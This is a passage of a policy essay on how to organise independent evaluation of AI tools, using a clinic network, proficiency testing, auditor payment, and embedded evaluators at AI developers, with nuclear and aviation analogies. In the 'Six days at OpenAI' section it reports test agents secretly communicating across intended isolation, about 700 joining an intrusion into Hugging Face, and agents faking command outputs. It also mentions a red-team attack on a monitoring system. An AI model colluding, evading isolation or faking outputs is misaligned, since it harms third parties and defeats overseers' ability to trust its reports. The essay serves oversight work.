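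The organisers kept those verdicts separate in a third exercise, which the Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) dates to July 2025. This time they tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge model disagreed with human graders on 15–36% of tasks and another on 23–41%, depending on the language. Agents seem harder to grade than written answers, though the two exercises used different models and tasks.

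Human graders also disagreed with each other, sometimes over the same record of an agent's actions. Some tasks were ambiguous, such as sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Graders also differed in how readily they marked a task "not applicable". The organisers left those tasks out when they calculated disagreement with the judge models, so a team that used the label freely could look more consistent because it had dropped the hard cases. A hub that allows "can't tell" as a grade should count how often each evaluator uses it.

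A separate part of the exercise tested two other models on cybersecurity puzzles. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success, but the choice of puzzle set had a large effect. In the 2024 exercise, by contrast, a small technical setting moved a score by several points. A hub probably can't tell in advance which details matter, so it should test a few variations before it writes a rule for 400 clinics. Repetition also matters. In one set of 79 puzzles, each model had mixed results on about half, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, so two sites that tried each puzzle once would often disagree by chance.

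All three exercises used models that are now old, and the organisers were more interested in the methods than in the scores. The institutes also had advantages that clinics lack, including technical staff and regular meetings.

Commercial auditors may well disagree more than these institutes did, since they compete with each other and have less reason to share code. Singapore's matching scheme doesn't show whether they do, because it paired different firms with different applications. A fair comparison would require several firms to evaluate the same system without seeing each other's answers.

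### Sending everyone the same known case

Medical laboratories use proficiency testing to check whether different sites meet the same standard. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results with the right answer or with those of similar laboratories. In 1947 two American doctors, Belk and Sunderman, published a survey in which hospital laboratories in Pennsylvania analysed identical samples. Many of the answers were badly wrong, although the laboratories had presumably been reporting results to doctors with confidence.

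American laboratories must now take part in proficiency testing for many common tests, typically with five samples three times a year and a pass mark of 80%. They have to test the samples the same way they test ordinary patients' samples, and they may not compare answers with other laboratories before the deadline. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, can lose the right to offer the test.

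Failure rates fell after federal rules extended proficiency testing to many smaller laboratories in the 1990s. This is some evidence that the testing improves results, but machines also improved in those years, and some weak laboratories probably stopped offering tests they kept failing. Laboratories may also take extra care with samples they recognise as proficiency tests. There is therefore a stronger case that proficiency testing reveals poor work than that it leads laboratories to improve.

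A hub could adapt the method by building a faulty copy of the note-writer. The hub would change the copy's instructions so that it makes ten known kinds of mistake, such as leaving out the second of two medicines, and run it on invented patients. The exercise needs two parts, because a language model can write a different draft each time. First, every local evaluator grades the same 30 stored drafts, which tests grading alone and takes each of them five hours at ten minutes a draft. Then each evaluator tests the live copy in the usual way, which also tests how well they choose cases.

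The pattern of misses helps to show what needs fixing.

| Result | Likely cause | What the hub should do |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator misses faults that most others find | That evaluator's skill or definitions | Grade drafts together and discuss the differences |
| Nearly everyone misses the same fault | The common method | Change the checklist |
| Evaluators do well on stored drafts but badly on the live copy | The way they choose cases | Give them a sampling rule |
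| Evaluators agree on the common case but report different error rates at their own clinics | Probably a real difference between sites | Investigate the clinic with the high rate |

The hub should expect some good evaluators to fail through bad luck. Suppose an evaluator has a 90% chance of finding each of the ten faults, and the pass mark is seven. She will fail about 1.3% of the time, so among 81 clinics with equally good evaluators, about one will fail per round on average. If the hub acts only after two failures in three rounds, it has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of acting against a good evaluator and about a 67% chance of acting against one who finds only 60% of faults.

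A proficiency test needs correct answers to score people against. If the hub scores them by how closely they match the majority, it will mark down a nurse who was the only one to notice a fault. Using test cases with planted faults avoids this, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The hub can use real incidents from its own sites as later test cases, with the patients' details removed.

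No AI programme appears to have reported a regular scheme of this kind for local evaluators. The 2024 exercise comes closest. It had no planted faults, but three teams tested the same model and one of them found a large error in its result.

### Certificates and accreditation

A clinic that hires an outside evaluator would like some proof of competence. The UK government considered three kinds:

- Professional certification or registration, for individuals who show that they have the right skills.
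- Process certification, for a particular procedure such as a bias audit.
- Accreditation, for firms that can show they do the work competently and impartially.

The first reason for all of them is that customers can't judge quality themselves. Some organisations already issue certificates in AI assurance, but none of them is accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. A clinic therefore has no easy way to tell a careful firm from one that merely presents itself well.

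The government chose to begin with individuals because it considers the market too immature for the other two, partly because the technical standards they would rely on are still developing. Certifying a process could suggest that experts agree on it when they do not, and could make firms slower to change a method that turns out to be poor. Certification can also be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, approval under one widely used scheme took an average of six months to a year, according to a 2021 survey that the government cites, and many firms decided not to seek it. A language model might change several times in that period.

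Singapore is less cautious than Britain, since it already plans to accredit testing firms. Both governments may be right for their own circumstances, because Singapore has a specific group of firms testing a specific kind of application, while the British plan covers everything from legal advice to technical audits.

People with experience of the work disagree about whether standards improve assessments. In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit. Interviewees broadly agreed that evaluators need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but not on how much of each or how to apply it. Some wanted standards because they would make the scope of an assessment clearer. Others said that in practice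 standards often narrow an assessment and limit what it can find. Interviewees also warned that certification might not make practice consistent enough to be effective. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are.

The objection that it is too early for fixed standards is serious. AI companies and outside evaluators told NPR in 2026 that the science of evaluation is far from able to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Government institutes have only recently begun to write common guidance. In February, CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for AI standards, described the network's views on automated testing as a "preliminary consensus" and was seeking public comment on its own draft guide. UK AISI (2026), its British counterpart, later linked to the network's best-practice document.

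Waiting for settled science would leave clinics without any protection from incompetent evaluators, possibly for many years. A hub or a government can require some things now without deciding which method is best. For example, it could require every evaluator to record the version of the tool, the instructions and settings, and how they chose and graded the cases. The institutes were able to trace their differences in 2024 because they had kept records like these.

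A certificate could also depend on recent results in proficiency tests, and expire after a year or two. The organiser can change the test cases as the tools change, which is easier than rewriting a national standard. Groves and colleagues recommend certification in separate modules, which would suit local evaluators because a nurse, for example, could qualify to check note-writing tools without learning to audit a bank's lending model.

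### When every site makes the same mistake

Consistency has a drawback, because sites that share a test can all miss the same fault. Suppose 20 sites use a tool with the same fault, and each site's evaluation has a 10% chance of missing it. The sites could use unrelated methods, so that their misses are independent, or they could all use the same test software from the hub.

| | Unrelated methods | One shared method |
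|---|---|---|
| Average number of sites that miss the fault | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that every site finds it | 12% | 90% |
| Chance that no site finds it | 1 in 100 billion billion | 10% |

The shared method looks much better most of the time, because all 20 sites usually get the right answer. But one time in ten they are all wrong, and a hub that checked only whether the sites agreed would not notice the error.

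The advantage of unrelated methods depends on sites sharing what they find. If the 18 sites that find the fault don't report it, the other two keep using a dangerous tool, and the average number of unprotected sites is two under either arrangement. If a site that finds the fault reports it to the hub, and the hub warns every site, unrelated methods protect all 20.

Real methods are never completely unrelated, because evaluators read the same guidance and learn from the same people. Suppose there is a 5% chance that no site's method can detect the fault, and otherwise each site misses it about 5% of the time. Each site still misses the fault about 10% of the time overall, but now there is a 5% chance that nobody finds it, and adding another 200 sites with the same blind spot would barely change that.

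The agent exercise gives examples of shared error. The instructions for one cybersecurity puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused 4 out of 10 attempts to fail. Both models failed all ten attempts at another puzzle, which needed a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, although the file opened normally in a web browser. Seah and colleagues found signs of such technical problems in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. They note that a more capable model might have worked around many of these problems, so the problems did not necessarily cause every failure.

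Repeating the broken test more often, or at more sites, would have produced very consistent results that understated the models' hacking ability. In a safety test, underestimating this ability is more dangerous than overestimating it. Someone had to read the records to find out why the attempts had failed.

A second test method is the most direct protection. Suppose the hub's main test software uses a language model to compare drafts with recordings, and misses 10% of serious faults. A pharmacist could also compare a sample of drafts with the medicines that patients collected. This check might miss 30% of serious faults, since it can't detect an invented symptom. If the two methods miss faults independently, both will miss only 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of them. Even a fairly crude second method can therefore be worth having, and the hub needs to run it on only some of the drafts for each new version.

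The second method has to be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. The organisers of the agent exercise used two judge models, but in most languages both tended to grade more leniently than people did. A clinic that relied on both would sometimes get the same wrong answer from each.

A second hub can find mistakes that the first hub's staff no longer notice. Each year, the two hubs could exchange ten randomly chosen deployments and evaluate them without seeing the earlier reports. They would then compare records wherever their verdicts differed, as the institutes did with the maths problems. At two weeks each, the ten evaluations would take 20 weeks of specialist time, about an eighth of what four evaluators can do in a year at 80% utilisation with no holidays. A busy hub might therefore start with three or four of its riskiest deployments. If both hubs use the same test software,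 they should run at least part of each exchanged evaluation without it.

Local evaluators can add some variety with much less effort. After the common monthly check, the nurse could spend an hour on whatever has seemed odd to her or her colleagues, such as drafts from one particular doctor or from consultations with a crying baby in the room. Most of those hours will turn up nothing, but when she finds a fault, the hub can add it to the common test so that the other clinics check for it too.

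## Who pays, who decides, and can evaluators inside a company stay independent?

If a nurse finds a fault in a clinic's note-writing tool, the clinic's director may not want to hear about it and the developer may not want other clinics to find out. Evaluators can probably stay independent inside an organisation if it can't cut their pay, edit their findings or send them home over an unwelcome result. In 2026 two AI developers gave some of these protections to some outside evaluators, but none of the announced terms lets an evaluator stop a release. The AI evidence is only a few months old and covers the terms of these arrangements more than their results. Nuclear power and aviation have much longer records, which include serious failures.

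### Advice or approval

If the hub only advises, the clinic's director can switch the tool on despite a bad report. Requiring the hub's approval protects patients from a hasty director, but it also gives the clinic a reason to hide problems. If a doctor admits to signing drafts without reading them, her colleagues might lose a tool they like. The hub may also be slow to admit that a tool it approved was unsafe.

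Outside testers of the most advanced models mostly advise developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their work as a way to check safety claims, catch blind spots and make risks more visible. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) shows the limits of this advisory role when time is short. OpenAI reported that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own outside testing campaigns confirmed the fix. The British government's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account. A body with the power to approve releases could have made OpenAI wait until the fix was independently verified.

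### Who pays the evaluator

Suppose a hub charges $20,000 a visit, and a clinic is likely to buy five more visits if it is happy with the first. A damning report then puts $100,000 of the hub's income at risk, which may lead even an honest evaluator to choose softer words.

A common fund removes most of this pressure. Four evaluators who together make 83 visits a year, at $20,000 per visit, cost about $1.7 million, so a flat levy on all 400 clinics would come to about $4,150 each. The hub's income would no longer depend on any one clinic's opinion of it. A clinic with a single low-risk tool might object to paying as much as one with ten dangerous ones, and the clinics could still jointly cut the levy if the hub annoyed enough of them. A state could pay instead, which would help poor clinics most, but governments can underfund evaluators too, as FedRAMP's reduced budget shows.

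The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment alone contributed. But a fund that paid a hub centrally could easily copy the repeat checks too.

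METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. One investigation last summer used a great deal of this free access.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

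The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, as the press reported. The original plan was for two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI then invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August.

Those return visits improved the investigation considerably. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the team already had. The team had thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of one of the agents' projects, but now learned that it was part of an agent's name, usually that of an agent organising hundreds of others. If the team had stopped after the planned two days, it might well have published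 the mistake.

A team of three could not have read all the evidence in that time. The final collection had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read them all. Three people reading eight hours a day, every day, would need more than seven years.

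The investigators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say have much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. The agents' analysis was also hard to check, because both it and the transcripts were difficult to interpret. In one search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol looked for cases where an agent had faked the output of one of its own commands. It found 96 but missed several others, including one by the agent that had started the message board. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. Nothing in the report suggests that it protected the other agents, but a model may miss a trick in a transcript for the same reason that it would use the trick itself. Someone using AI to read evidence should run at least part of the search with a different company's model.

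Wijk and colleagues accepted no fee, but they used an estimated $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI also raised their rate limit tenfold between the first visit and the third. They could not have worked on this scale without that help, so OpenAI had a good deal of influence over the investigation.

OpenAI also influenced what the team could examine and publish. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI chose the dates in scope. It could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, although the investigators' private report had more than a hundred. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they mention. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging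 companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected judgement calls in their drafting and editing, though they stand by their findings. Still, an evaluator who needs to be invited back has a reason to be tactful even when the company isn't paying them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access. Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but Reuters reported in October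 that the two were still working out access and reporting.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says the team has six members and describes a three-level scheme. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. METR, at the top level, has similar publication rights and much wider access.

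OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models might secretly work against their developer, and METR will examine bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training that rewards a model for successful actions). Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and correct training. The table compares the terms, using the two developers' announcements, Apollo's announcement as quoted by Zvi, and press reports.

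| Evaluator and developer | Access | Payment | Publication | Talking to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August, 3 people for 6 days | Transcripts and agents' messages, but not the main model involved | No fee, about $400,000 in credits | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Nine researchers, at the team's request |
| METR at Anthropic, from October, 6 people | Company laptops, offices and most systems that risk teams use | No fee | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
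| SecureBio at Anthropic | Biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Needs Anthropic's approval | Not reported |
| Apollo at OpenAI, 6 people for 4 months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Not reported | Two reports, from which OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Pre-approved staff, or others on request |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of the model and records from one large training run | No fee | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Not reported |
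| Transluce at OpenAI, 6 weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Not reported | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Pre-approved researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Not reported | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Works with OpenAI's researchers |

Evaluators' publication rights have improved quickly. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Under the November terms, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions.

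Apollo's rule on interviews is more awkward because Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. If an employee said a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could look for records of the gap, but the remark might never appear in the report if Apollo found none.

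Since the October agreement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. METR had already been reviewing such reports for a year, and these two don't show what the new access adds. On 22 October it described a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI announced four assessments in November, but none appears to have produced a public report yet.

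### Secrets and narrow access

The companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. An evaluator who sees how Anthropic trains a model could take the method to a competitor, perhaps without meaning to. A small nonprofit may also be easier to attack than a large company. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reuters reports that the developers have discussed having their own staff watch embedded evaluators at work.

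But evaluators sometimes need commercially valuable information to judge a risk. How a company rewards a model in training is a trade secret, and it may also be why the model cheats. Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

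Critics consider the November terms far weaker than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff might mention problems that aren't in any formal document. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve or reject individual members of the teams. Zvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of Amodei's proposal, but he welcomes the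 four assessors as credible partners doing useful work.

Some of the evaluators also have ties to the companies. Zvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough to check Anthropic, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a building with some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors are stricter about personal relationships. However, METR (2026) wrote in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI-driven research, and criticised the staff survey behind it for its small sample and its wording. So METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but this doesn't show whether it ever holds back.

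Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In the Hugging Face investigation, a single incident produced far more than three people could read, which supports his argument. In the same article as Krell, John Strand, who owns another security company, welcomed the arrangement as the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both could be right if Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

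Evaluators have made proposals of their own. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter that asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes three studies of each developer:

- whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour than the incidents found so far
- whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught
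- how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research

METR also wants private interviews with staff, prompt publication and an open account of what a company withheld. OpenAI acknowledged that its agreement with METR covers less than METR's own plan for studying alignment, and no law requires a developer to accept the rest of that plan.

### Working for two laboratories at once

According to one of Reuters' sources, one proposal in the October negotiations would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, because an evaluator with access to Anthropic's training records who also worked with OpenAI's engineers could reveal a secret just by asking them an unusually well-informed question.

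Exclusive one-year contracts would stop companies from sharing scarce specialists. Suppose each of the six companies that signed the White House accord on AI safety needs an expert in faked command outputs for two months a year. One person could serve all six in turn, though some companies would have to wait if three had an incident in the same month, or if the first had a follow-up question while the expert was at the fourth. With exclusive contracts, the six companies would need six experts, each using that skill for only two months of the year. Ordinary evaluation teams would be hard to staff too. Six evaluators at each of the six companies would come to 36, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff in all.

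The rule would be less restrictive if it applied to people rather than organisations. METR, which had agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in November, could then keep a separate team at each. But the teams would learn less from each other unless the rules allowed them to discuss their findings. For example, Wijk and colleagues note that agents at other companies have also set up improvised message boards. An evaluator who had seen this at one company would know to look for it at the next.

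A better rule might restrict what evaluators share instead of whom they work for. Evaluators could share descriptions of faults and ways to detect them, but not model designs, training methods or release plans. Each company could have a few days to object that a description reveals a secret. This would require some trust and someone to settle disputes, which may be why an outright ban is tempting.

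### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The inspectors work at the plant every day, attend meetings and watch operators in the control room. Specialists from the agency's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as fire protection or radiation safety. This resembles the hub-and-spoke design, except that the person on site works for the hub.

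The inspectors' rights come from federal rules rather than from an agreement with the plant. The operator must provide office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to, and the operator may not punish an employee for reporting a safety concern to the NRC. The NRC publishes inspection reports and can order an operator to shut down a reactor. Operators pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but they can't stop paying or ask for a different inspector.

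METR's team at Anthropic has offices and access that look fairly similar. But Anthropic granted that access and can presumably end it. METR can publish its concerns, but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

The NRC also rotates its inspectors, and has generally limited a posting at one plant to seven years. Inspectors who stay too long may make friends with the people they inspect, or stop noticing a leak they have walked past for years. Inspectors who move too often spend much of their time learning new plants. If learning a plant takes six months, that is 7% of a seven-year posting but 25% of a two-year one. Apollo's team at OpenAI has only four months, so even one month of learning would take 25% of its time.

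Independent inspectors who are on site every day can still miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid in one place, down to its thin steel lining. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant. Congress's audit office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion but lacked accurate information about the plant's condition. One reason was that the agency considered the operator a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

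### Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

American aviation uses an arrangement closer to the clinic's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved manufacturers choose some of their own employees to check designs on the agency's behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the agency could never hire enough engineers to do all the checking itself. But the manufacturer pays these employees and decides their promotions.

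Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, and found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who did the agency's work.

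A committee of the US House of Representatives found more direct evidence in 2020. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some of these employees knew, but did not tell the FAA, that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic.

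Not every official review blamed delegation itself. A committee appointed by the Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective, and recommended improving it rather than ending it. The two conclusions are compatible, because using the manufacturer's engineers may be sensible if they can speak freely to the regulator and the regulator understands enough to ask good questions. A law passed in December 2020 moved toward meeting these conditions by giving the FAA a role in approving individual employees for the work, protecting their direct communication with the agency and barring the manufacturer from interfering with them.

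### Rules for the clinic and its hub

The nurse who checks the note-writer is in much the same position as Boeing's authorised employees, because she applies the hub's standards while the clinic pays her salary. No AI programme appears to have tested the following arrangements for someone like her, but each addresses a weakness already seen in the nuclear or aviation cases or in the AI companies' first agreements.

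The nurse needs the right to take a concern to the hub without asking her manager. The agreement between clinic and hub could say that she may send drafts and test results directly, with patients' details removed, and that the hub must answer within two working days. Her manager can receive copies at the same time but can't edit them first.

Protecting the local evaluator is harder in a small clinic. If only one person checks the tool, everybody will know who complained, even if the report is anonymous. If every local evaluator sends the hub a short form each month, including when nothing is wrong, writing to the hub is routine and doesn't look like an accusation. 81 clinics would send 972 forms a year. At five minutes each, the hub would need about 81 hours, or ten working days, to read them.

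The clinic should also have to give the hub its reasons before it removes a local evaluator from the role. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why. One of them had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Zvi reports that the stated reason involved improper sharing of information with outside safety partners, and leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, other employees may now hesitate to talk to an evaluator. If a clinic removes a nurse from the role two weeks after she reports a fault and cites her timekeeping, her colleagues won't know whether that was the real reason, but the hub could at least ask to see the evidence.

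Specialists at the hub should change clinics every few years. If each of the 81 clinics gets a new named evaluator every four years, and the newcomer's first visit takes two extra days, the changes would add about 40 days of work a year. That is roughly 5% of the time four evaluators have at 80% utilisation, which seems reasonable for having someone new assess each clinic. The outgoing evaluator could join the first visit at a few of the riskiest clinics, but should probably not tell the newcomer which faults to expect until the end.

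A specialist who helped a clinic choose and set up a tool shouldn't also decide whether it is safe enough to use, because she may be reluctant to find fault with her own advice. In a team of four, two evaluators could advise one group of clinics and approve tools for another, while the other two do the reverse. They would still be colleagues and might be reluctant to reject each other's work, so the hub could ask a second hub to decide on the most dangerous tools.

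Most tools don't need anyone's approval. For an appointment chatbot, advice is enough, and waiting for permission would do more harm than good. For a tool that could put a wrong dose in a patient's record, the clinic could agree in advance not to start using it without the hub's approval. The clinic's governing board might keep the right to override the hub, but only in a written decision that names the risk and expires after, say, three months. This would let the clinic act in an emergency but make it awkward to keep using the tool indefinitely without approval.

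The hub also needs the right to tell other clinics about a fault in the developer's product. The purchase contract could give the developer five working days to identify trade secrets in the hub's report, but no right to delay a warning about a danger to patients. The developer could add a reply but not block the report. Clinics should negotiate these terms before they buy, preferably together, because a developer has little reason to agree once 400 clinics depend on the tool.
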